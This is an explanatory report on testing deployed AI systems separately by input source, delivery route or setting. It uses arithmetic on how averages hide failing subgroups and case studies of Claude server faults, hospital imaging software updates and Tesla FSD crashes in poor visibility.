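# Testing deployed AI systems for failures confined to one input source, route or setting

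## What does it mean to test a deployed AI system by subgroup?

Testing a deployed AI system by subgroup means measuring how well it works for separate sets of cases, such as the images from one make of scanner or the requests that pass through one pool of servers. The usual alternative is a single average over everything the system handles. An average is easy to report and track, but it can look good while the system fails often for a small share of cases from one source, as has happened in recorded incidents. The subgroups in this report are defined by where the data came from, how it reached the model, and the conditions in which someone was using the system. Much of the public debate about uneven AI performance is instead about groups of people, such as women or older patients.

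### The system and its errors

An AI model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. A deployed system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, hardware and people around it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, uses a similar definition and notes that the model is commonly only a small part of the system. This broad definition matters for testing because patients can get worse service from a radiology system even when its model is unchanged, if a technician alters a scanner's settings or an engineer rewrites the code that resizes images before the model receives them.

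*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats a system as deployed once it goes into at least partial working operation. By this standard, a pilot in a single hospital ward counts as deployment.

A label is the correct answer used to score an output. For a model that estimates house prices, the label is the sale price; for a model that looks for cancer in X-rays, it may come from a biopsy or years of follow-up. The error rate is the share of labelled cases in which the output was wrong, so 50 wrong outputs in 1,000 cases is an error rate of 5%. Where different mistakes have different consequences, medical studies use two measures instead. Sensitivity is the share of real disease cases that the system catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly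 clears.

The choice of measure can determine which failures a monitor finds. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes research on how seven models for predicting acute kidney injury performed over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, so tracking only the ranking would have missed that their predicted probabilities had drifted away from actual outcomes.

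### Sources, routes and contexts

A subgroup is a set of cases that share a recorded or discovered property. Some papers and software tools call it a slice.

An input source is where data originate, such as a scanner model. The *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, cites a lung-nodule detector with a sensitivity of 65% on GE equipment and 69% on Canon equipment. Its false positives varied from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient, depending on the manufacturer. Buyers could see results by manufacturer for only three of the 20 products, and results by hospital for none.

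An exposure route is the path by which an input reaches the model or a user reaches the service. For example, a company may offer one chatbot through its own app and through a cloud reseller. The two routes may run on different servers with different settings, although customers believe they are using the same product. "Exposure route" is a nonstandard working term, and engineers usually name the part of the path that concerns them, such as a server pool or an interface.

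A deployment context is the setting and conditions of use. For a driver-assistance system, heavy rain at night is one context and a dry afternoon is another.

These categories can overlap. A hospital is a context and its record system is a source, so a tester who finds high error rates at that hospital does not know at first which one is causing the errors.

Demographic subgroups, such as those based on age, sex or ethnicity, describe the person a case concerns, whereas subgroups based on source, route or context describe how the case reached the system. The law in many countries protects people on demographic grounds and has nothing comparable for scanner models. Fairness research has also concentrated on demographic subgroups. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness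 in healthcare AI and found that 66 of them (90%) compared demographic groups. Only four (5%) used system and institutional variables, such as scanner vendor, the strength of a scanner's magnetic field or hospital location. The reviewers searched for papers on bias mitigation, so a lean towards demographics is unsurprising, and the count is little evidence of how often engineers compare scanners for ordinary quality control. It does indicate which groups researchers tend to consider when they ask who might be at risk.

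One case can belong both to a subgroup defined by its input source and to subgroups defined by the patient. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres and broke down the results by X-ray manufacturer, age and ethnicity. A 62-year-old Asian woman whose images came from a Siemens machine therefore counts in three subgroups. In these data, manufacturer was also related to centre and ethnicity. All 2,347 women with Siemens images attended the same centre, where 8.8% of women were Asian, compared with 18.6% at the other. A difference in results between machines could therefore partly reflect differences between centres or patients.

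### How an average conceals a failing route

Suppose 98% of cases reach a system by route A, where its error rate is 5%, and 2% by route B, where its error rate is 30%. For 10,000 cases, the arithmetic is as follows.

| | Share of cases | Error rate | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 98% | 5% | 9,800 | 490 |
| Route B | 2% | 30% | 200 | 60 |
| All cases | 100% | 5.5% | 10,000 | 550 |

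The overall error rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 4.9% + 0.6% = 5.5%. It would be 5.0% if route B worked as well as route A. People who depend on route B receive a wrong output 30% of the time, six times as often as people on route A, but this raises the overall error rate by only half a percentage point.

The average moves by the subgroup's share of cases multiplied by the subgroup gap, here 0.02 × 25 points = 0.5 points. A large gap in a small subgroup therefore has little effect on the average. If route A's error rate stays at 5%, an alarm set to sound when the overall rate exceeds 6% will not sound until route B's error rate passes 55%. An unrelated improvement can also cancel the signal. If route A's error rate fell from 5% to about 4.5%, the overall rate would return to 5.0% even though route B had not improved.

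Chance adds to the difficulty. If a system's true error rate is a steady 5% and its operator labels 1,000 randomly chosen cases a month, the measured rate will be off by half a percentage point or more in about half of all months, so a change of that size is no reason to investigate.

The example is deliberately extreme, but researchers who study performance decay expect uneven decay to be common. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the premise that performance may fall severely for some subgroups and hardly change for others. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, make the same point about patients and add that significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians notice a decline themselves.

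### Release testing, input monitoring and performance testing

People use the word "monitoring" loosely, and in doing so they run together activities that answer different questions.

Developers test an AI system before release to find out whether it is good enough to put into use. They run it on labelled cases collected in advance, mostly under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues observe that such conditions cannot account for the dynamics of real use, and that many AI systems can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so one good result is not conclusive. Developers can and should break down release tests by subgroup, but these tests can cover only the sources and routes that exist at the time, not a scanner that a hospital buys two years later. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, therefore treat monitoring as a continuation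 of testing while the system is in use.

Testers can detect a change in inputs by comparing incoming data with a reference set. This requires no labels, so it is fast and takes little work. A change in which inputs arrive is called covariate shift. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used for younger ones. The same comparison works across places as well as time, so a hospital group can check whether this month's images differ from last year's or whether one site's images differ from another's.

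To test whether performance has fallen, a tester compares the system's outputs with correct answers. Dolin and colleagues treat this as a separate statistical test with a tolerance, the largest decline the operator has agreed in advance to accept. If M₀ is performance before deployment, M₁ is performance now and τ is the tolerance, the tester checks whether M₀ − M₁ is greater than τ. For example, if accuracy was 95% before deployment and the tolerance is two points, the tester checks whether true accuracy is now below 93%. The same test can be run on a single subgroup by calculating M₀ and M₁ from that subgroup's cases alone.

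A change in a system's inputs doesn't always reduce its performance. The system may handle unfamiliar data well, so Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, distinguish benign shifts from harmful ones and warn that detectors that check only inputs will raise false alarms over benign shifts. Performance can also drop while the inputs stay the same. For example, when new clinical guidelines change the diagnosis for a given set of test results, the system's old answers become wrong. This is called outcome shift, or concept drift in many papers, and a detector that checks only inputs will miss it, however sensitive it is.

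In an experiment on simulated radio channels, input drift was a poor guide to model error. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, studied a model that estimates how a signal becomes distorted on its way to a base station. They adjusted several detectors so that each would raise false alarms in 5% of time windows under familiar conditions, then changed the conditions. In one unfamiliar setting, the model's error was no worse than before, yet the input-drift detector raised an alarm in 43% of windows. In another, the error had grown severely, but the same detector raised an alarm in only 13%. Across all conditions, it raised alarms in 38% of harmful windows and 31% of harmless ones, so an alarm gave very little information about whether a window was harmful. A monitor that estimated the model's error raised alarms in 82% of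 harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones.

Those last figures are probably better than what is possible elsewhere. Radio transmitters send known reference signals, which Darabi and colleagues could use as a noisy substitute for labels. Hospitals and chatbot companies seldom have an equivalent. The input detector's failure is easier to generalize, because comparing inputs does not measure whether the outputs were right.

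Input monitoring is still useful. It can give a warning on the first day, long before labels exist, and it can guide the choice of which cases to label. Dolin and colleagues propose first looking for a change in the data, then testing performance if there is one, and then identifying the subgroups affected. An operator who does this needs to run the first step by subgroup as well. If only the 2% of cases on route B look different, the overall distribution of inputs will barely change, and the later steps may never begin.

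Practice lags well behind these proposals. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Monitoring tools have also had little testing in the field. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, Naveed and colleagues found nine that evaluated it in live production and 45 with no formal evaluation.

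### How a test can go wrong

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement that the tester keeps unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. In monitoring, the null hypothesis is usually that performance is within tolerance, for instance that the error rate on route B is no higher than 5%. The test can raise a false alarm by reporting a failure when performance is within tolerance (a Type I error), or it can miss a failure when performance is outside tolerance (a Type II error). The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a failure of a given size, and it depends heavily on the number of labelled cases.

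Suppose an operator has labels for 20 cases from route B and decides to raise an alarm if four or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, as it should be, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.6%. If the true rate is 30%, the test's power, or chance of detecting the failure, is about 89%. But if the true rate is 15%, three times what it should be, the power is only about 35%. If route B carries 2% of traffic, a random sample must contain 1,000 cases to yield 20 from that route on average.

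Lowering the threshold to two or three errors would catch more failures but cause more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports this trade-off for input-drift detectors in simulated 30-day monitoring cycles. The population stability index, a common score for how far a distribution has moved, gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 cases. A Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard of evidence for each test when many are run at once, cut the false alarms substantially but often made the detectors less sensitive to real changes.

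Subgroup results usually have low statistical power, even in large studies. Warren and colleagues studied more than 45,000 women, yet 25 of their 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 positive cases. The subgroup for Siemens machines had 35. In that subgroup, replacing the second human reader with AI lowered sensitivity by 5.7 percentage points, a difference of two cancers. The 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) ran from a fall of 14.3 points to no change. With so few cases, the study can't show whether the drop was chance or the first sign that the system works badly on those machines.

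## Which failures have been confined to one source, route or setting?

Some recorded failures are clearer than the London result for Siemens machines, because they were larger or because engineers and doctors traced them to a cause. The most detailed accounts cover a chatbot's servers, software that processes hospital scans, and driving software in poor visibility.

### Claude's servers in August and September 2025

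Anthropic, a US company, develops the Claude family of AI models. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own apps, its API (the interface through which other software sends requests), or two cloud resellers, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. Anthropic aims to give users the same quality of response on every platform, but in August 2025 three separate faults prevented this at the same time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults.

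| Fault | Models | Route | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | All routes, at very different rates | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September |
| Stray characters and code errors in output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API | 25 August to 2 September |
| Software discarded the likeliest words | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API | From 25 or 26 August; rollback began on 4 September |

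From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Short requests sent to these servers got worse answers, and Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the rules that spread traffic across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

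Misrouting was far less common for the resellers' customers. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004%, or four requests in a million, on Vertex AI. A tester with access only to Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong while other users were complaining.

These percentages count misrouted requests, some of which may still have produced good answers. Anthropic has not published how much worse the answers were, so outsiders cannot calculate the subgroup gap. If, for example, misrouted requests failed 25 percentage points more often than the rest, the overall failure rate rose by 0.008 × 25 = 0.2 points in early August and by 0.16 × 25 = 4 points in the worst hour. A monthly sample of 1,000 scored cases would not have revealed a rise of 0.2 points.

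About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That figure is compatible with a misrouting rate of 0.8%, because the more messages a user sends, the more likely it is that at least one is misrouted. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. At the peak rate of 16%, a user who sent two messages would have had about the same chance.

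The chances of misrouting were not independent from one request to the next, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a long run of poor answers while others had none. The 30% figure overstates how many people had a bad experience, since it includes those for whom one misrouted message made no noticeable difference. It also doesn't show how bad the experience was for a few.

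The stray characters were easier to recognize. On 25 August engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind Anthropic's API. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers identified the cause and reversed the change within eight days.

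The remaining fault took the most work to explain. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software then picks one at random from the more likely ones. On TPUs, many chips share this calculation. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token when a user had turned the randomness off. Some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and they sometimes ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

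The workaround had been hiding another bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Results also depended on which operations ran before or after and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The failures affected requests processed in certain batch sizes on one kind of chip, a pattern no user could have described.

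Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5. It reversed the change for Opus 3 after users reported matching problems, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released new code to small groups first, but none of this caught the faults. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding task can still end in working code after a bad step, so the score for the finished task may hardly change.

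The misrouting would have been hard to find by sampling. If an evaluation had sent 1,000 prompts through the live service in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers, and none would have if the evaluation had bypassed the live routing.

Users began to complain in early August, before Anthropic's tests had detected the faults, but engineers could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The reports seemed to contradict one another because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made examples of the problem harder to find. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine. Engineers made the first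 repair to the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the routing fault began.

In response, Anthropic committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. The first measure matters more for a fault like the misrouting, because even a very sensitive evaluation can't detect the fault if its prompts never reach the faulty servers.

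### Claude Code in spring 2026

Some months later, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, which reached users of Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK. None of the changes touched the API, so a developer who sent requests directly to the same models at the time would have seen no decline.

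On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At the higher setting the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. The change was a deliberate decision rather than a fault. Internal tests had found that lower effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged this a good trade. Many users disagreed. They could have changed the setting back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April.

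A bug in the change of 26 March affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can refer to why it made an edit. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, engineers wrote code to delete the older reasoning once, when the session resumed, but the code deleted it again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of its own reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the same bug caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast, because each deletion also forced the system to reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored.

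This bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and trial use by Anthropic staff. Few tests involve returning to a session left idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

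On 16 April engineers added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions it sends to the model with the user's request. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions line by line, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

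These problems closely resembled those of 2025. Anthropic says that "each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", and that together the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first, and it again relied on users' reports to find them. Unlike in 2025, Anthropic has not published what share of users or sessions each change reached, so the size of the subgroups is unknown.

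The faults were also in a different part of the system, the software between the API and the user. Even perfect continuous testing of the production API would have found no problem in March 2026, because the API was working correctly. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public build of Claude Code. It also plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

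### Scanner and software updates in hospitals

Some differences between input sources are long-standing, such as the lung-nodule detector's four-point difference in sensitivity between GE and Canon equipment. Others appear suddenly, when a supplier updates software that a hospital already uses. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists describes two such cases in its hospital guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026).

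De Vries and colleagues reported one such failure in 2023, at a screening site that used a commercial AI tool to pick out mammograms that might show cancer, so that those women could be recalled for further tests. After a routine upgrade to the mammography system's software, the tool's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all exams. The clinical team noticed because the false positives threatened to overwhelm them. The AI tool itself had not changed, but the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, and the tool was highly sensitive to both.

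The site fixed the problem by setting a new threshold, the score above which the tool flags an image, for the upgraded software. The recall rate then returned to the expected level, and the tool still had high sensitivity for cancers, including those that appear between screening rounds. The tool had evidently kept much of its ability to rank suspicious images above harmless ones, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. The kidney-injury models described earlier drifted in a similar way. Sensitivity alone would have been a poor way to detect the problem at the screening site, because flagging more images does not make a tool miss more cancers.

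The failure was hard to overlook at that one site because it changed the site's average recall rate. It would have been much less visible to a supplier that pooled results from many hospitals. The rate tripled to nearly 50%, so it must have started at about 16% and risen by some 33 points. If the site were one of 20 equally busy sites, the pooled rate would have risen by less than two points.

The other case involved an update to the AI tool itself. A hospital used the tool to count and measure lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. Soon after the update, staff saw discrepancies in the number and size of the nodules it reported. They compared the old and new versions on the same scans, and the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change decisions about follow-up.

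Both versions analysed the same scans, so differences between patients cannot explain the result. But the comparison does not show which version was right. The new one may have been more accurate, and some patients whose follow-up would have changed may have been better off. Even then, if a patient's first scan went through the old version and the second through the new one, a difference between the versions' measurements could look like growth. The College gives these percentages without the number of scans, so their precision is unclear.

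The guidance also gives a hypothetical example in which an emergency department uses an AI tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is not approved for children and does not assess their scans, but the hospital puts adults and children on the same list. A child with bleeding in the skull waits several hours. The radiographer who took the scan saw the abnormality but did not report it, assuming that the tool would. Checking only the tool's outputs for errors would not reveal this failure, because the tool produced no output for the child. In 2022, the American College of Radiology warned about a real case in which an AI tool had failed to detect bleeding in a child's skull.

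Although age is a demographic property, the failure in this example was in the path by which scans reached the radiologist. The hospital repairs that path by keeping the tool for adults and sending every child's head scan straight to the top of the list.

### How the Royal College proposes to catch such failures

British regulations give hospitals a starting point for finding these subgroups. Since October 2024, providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps staff interpret images made with ionizing radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must record the company, the product, the current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the product and the current version. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests adding other AI medical devices. The inventory would help a hospital date the lung-nodule update but not the mammography upgrade, because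 the required entries cover the AI tool but not the scanner's software.

The College also wants departments to compare an AI tool's performance across scanners and image-processing software, and to monitor it especially closely after any update or new equipment. Staff should check whether the tool's findings are accurate, whether people use it as intended, and whether it processes all the scans it should. The last check is the one that would find the children in the hypothetical emergency department.

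The College's suggested questions for suppliers treat patient groups and scanners less evenly. It suggests hospitals ask whether the supplier has evaluated performance by sex, age, ethnicity and deprivation. The only suggested question about scanners is whether the supplier revalidates performance when new equipment or image-processing updates arrive. A supplier could truthfully answer yes without ever publishing a result for any particular scanner.

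For the audit itself, the College sets out a worked protocol for a tool that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity, on chest X-rays. It is a plan, and does not report a failure. The hospital first runs the tool in "shadow mode", in which clinicians cannot see its results, and then repeats the audit once the tool is in live use. During the shadow phase, staff can calculate an enhanced detection rate:

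enhanced detection rate = extra true cases found by the AI ÷ all confirmed cases

If an audit confirmed 100 cases of pneumothorax and the AI had flagged four that the original radiology reports missed, the rate would be 4%. This rate measures the tool's potential benefit before the tool can influence anyone's decisions.

The simpler version of the audit reviews only X-rays that the tool flagged, so it can measure how often a flag is correct but can't find the cases that the tool missed. The more thorough version searches radiology reports for mentions of pneumothorax and sends disagreements between the report and the AI to an expert. Where both agree that the lung is normal, the protocol counts the AI as correct, even if the radiologist and the tool both missed a pneumothorax. That could matter for a scanner that produces poor images, which are harder for both to read.

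In the College's hypothetical example of a warning sign, disagreement between the AI and human readers on pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. This should prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring of all pneumothorax detections until staff understand the cause. If the hospital has five equally busy X-ray machines, disagreement could have risen from 3% to 8% on every machine, or to 28% on one machine while the other four stayed at 3%, since (4 × 3% + 28%) ÷ 5 = 8%. Reviewers could quickly tell which had happened if they recorded the machine for each case. The written protocol doesn't include that step, although the College's general advice is to compare scanners.

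A single hospital will often have too few cases for such a breakdown. The College keeps a national register of AI tools that hospitals can use to find others with the same product, and it encourages them to share audit findings. Hospitals with the same scanner and software version could then work together to look for a problem that none of them has enough patients to find alone.

### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

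Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, controls the car while the driver remains responsible for supervising it. The system relies only on cameras to monitor the road. Tesla used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, and when it began to drop the radar, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognize when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. This software appears to fail when visibility is poor, which is the condition it is meant to detect.

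The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD driving system in October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and published its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

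Tesla started developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it sent NHTSA its report on a fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025 the company announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. But in March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so the agency could not separate crashes by software version.

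NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation, under the same title the day it closed the preliminary evaluation. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage, and includes six more recent incidents that may be related. An engineering analysis typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, but does not commit the agency to one.

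Nine crashes among millions of cars would hardly change a fleet-wide crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with the system engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

The design also makes it harder to count cases by visibility. If the software does not recognize that the cameras are blinded, the car's own records may not mark the drive as one with poor visibility. A count based on the software's warnings would leave out the drives in which the warning failed. NHTSA allowed for this in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026. The agency asks about crashes in which the car detected reduced visibility and about those in which a later assessment or a consumer's complaint identified it.

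The subgroup may not include ordinary rain and darkness, since wipers and headlights can deal with them. For fog, smoke and glare, the agency asks in its letter how far away the system can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures their relative speed, compared with clear, well-lit conditions. The agency also asks how long the system takes to recognize each condition and to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognize at all. It requests material related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

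The answers could show whether FSD sees less well in fog than in clear air, and by how much. They are less likely to show how much more often it crashes in fog. Calculating that requires the distance cars have driven in fog using FSD, but the agency asked for mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model, not by weather. Tesla may not have that figure, for the reason already given.

The investigation was still open when NHTSA sent the letter, and no recall or closure appears to have become public by early December 2026. The agency's published position is still that the evidence "raise[s] concerns", and it has not concluded that the vehicles have a safety defect.

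### Why these cases give no failure rate

People discovered all of these failures because the effects became hard to ignore. Claude's users complained, the mammography team faced a large number of recalls, and cars crashed. Failures with less obvious effects are less likely to be documented. For most of August 2025, while the misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, Anthropic could not distinguish complaints about it from the usual ones. If the load-balancing change had not spread the problem to more requests, it might have continued for much longer, and a company with a similar fault that stayed small might never learn of it.

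The record is also limited because organizations do not publish every failure they find. Anthropic says it does not usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, and few hospitals publish their internal audits. A company that reports its faults can therefore look less reliable than a competitor that has the same faults and keeps them private.

The cases show that one route or software version can fail badly while others work normally. They cannot show how often this happens, or whether scanners cause more trouble than server pools, because nobody has counted the sources and routes that people checked and found working. The recorded failures are probably larger than typical ones, since large failures are easier to notice. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to choose subgroups in advance, publish every result and use larger subgroups than most of those in the London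 breast-screening study.

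## Why test these subgroups, and which ones are worth testing?

Testing each source or route separately can reveal failures that an overall error rate hides. The overall rate can stay within tolerance while one route fails badly, as the example of routes A and B showed. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of monitoring in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* and likewise warn that global measures hide local failures unless someone breaks the results down. Nobody knows how often AI systems fail on a single source or route, so the case for testing cannot rest on how common these failures are.

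Breaking results down by source or route also tends to identify something an engineer can repair or switch off. The mammography site whose recall rate tripled after a software upgrade solved the problem with a new threshold. Gaps between groups of people can be harder to close. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes a separate threshold for one age group, which raised sensitivity by 4.71% but left it well below the average. These are only two examples, and some scanner faults need a retrained model. Still, an operator can usually disconnect a server pool within hours. A hospital could also withdraw a tool from one age group, but treating people differently by age raises legal questions that don't usually arise with scanners.

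Systems often already log the data needed for grouping. Image files normally record the make of the scanner, and routing software can record which server handled a request. These groupings don't require patients' ethnicity, which hospitals often do not know and which was missing for 14% of the exams in a large US mammography study, described next.

### What an audit by demographic group can miss

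In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial AI tool on 163,449 screening exams from four hospitals. They measured its AUC, the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher score than a randomly chosen case without cancer. The overall AUC was 0.91, and they found no statistically significant difference by race, ethnicity or age. But the AUC was only 0.80 for exams with calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. Nearly half of the cancers (627 of 1,368) had calcifications, so an audit limited to demographic groups would have missed a weakness that affected a large part of the tool's work.

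The study supports looking beyond demographics more strongly than it supports comparing scanners. Calcifications are a feature of the breast, not of the input source or route, and 99.8% of the exams came from one manufacturer's scanners. The demographic result is also less reassuring for small groups. Only 27 of the cancers were in women recorded as Hispanic, too few to measure the tool's sensitivity in that group to within about 17 percentage points.

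Researchers seldom make the wider comparison when they study fairness. Of the 73 healthcare studies that Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed, only the four mentioned earlier used system or institutional groupings, and one of those compared scanner vendors. The reviewers suspect that data availability affects which groupings researchers choose, because the popular public datasets mainly record legally protected characteristics, but they did not examine researchers' reasons.

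They also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, and identified 11 groups at risk. These included dialysis patients, whose fluctuating blood tests might cause errors in a tool that predicts stable results. Only one of the groups was defined by institution. It consisted of patients from outside Stanford, who were underrepresented in the training data. Nobody named a device or a record system, but one of the interview questions was about which "groups of patients or clinicians" might be harmed, so answers about people were to be expected. An operator could ask the staff who run the scanners and servers a similar question about sources and routes.

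### How many failures trigger no alarm?

Subgroup tests are more useful if ordinary monitoring doesn't catch most failures quickly. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, collected 36 incidents from public records and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Anthropic's misrouting would count as silent.

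The 53% covers only the 36 incidents Bajaj drew from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems, academic papers and the press, so it is not an estimate for deployed systems in general. Faults that an alarm catches within minutes rarely end up in court, which raises the silent share, but faults that nobody ever notices cannot be in the collection, which lowers it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Even if the incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 68%.

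The classification has weaknesses too. Bajaj alone labelled the full set of incidents. A second engineer labelled 20 of them and agreed on the type of failure in all 20, but did not check which incidents were silent. One type, failures of the evaluation process itself, is silent by definition. Without its five incidents, the share of silent incidents falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. The public sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which is not an AI system. Bajaj treats a similar share of 52% in an enlarged set of 50 incidents as confirmation, but the 14 added incidents are composites that Bajaj built from anonymized patterns.

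A silent failure can also affect users in every subgroup. In one of Bajaj's main examples, a lawyer filed case citations that ChatGPT had invented, and any user could have received those. The study gives good reason to doubt that error alerts are enough, but it provides little evidence of how many of the missed failures a comparison of routes would have found.

### Objections to testing many subgroups

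An operator can divide the same data in a very large number of ways. Ten scanner models, 20 hospitals, six software versions and four server pools give 10 × 20 × 6 × 4 = 4,800 combinations. With 48,000 labelled cases, the average combination contains ten. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing every combination would produce about 240 false alarms even if the system had no faults. Statistical corrections for many tests reduce that number but also make the tests miss more real failures. It is better to choose a short list of subgroups before seeing the results, and to leave the search for unnamed subgroups to methods designed for it.

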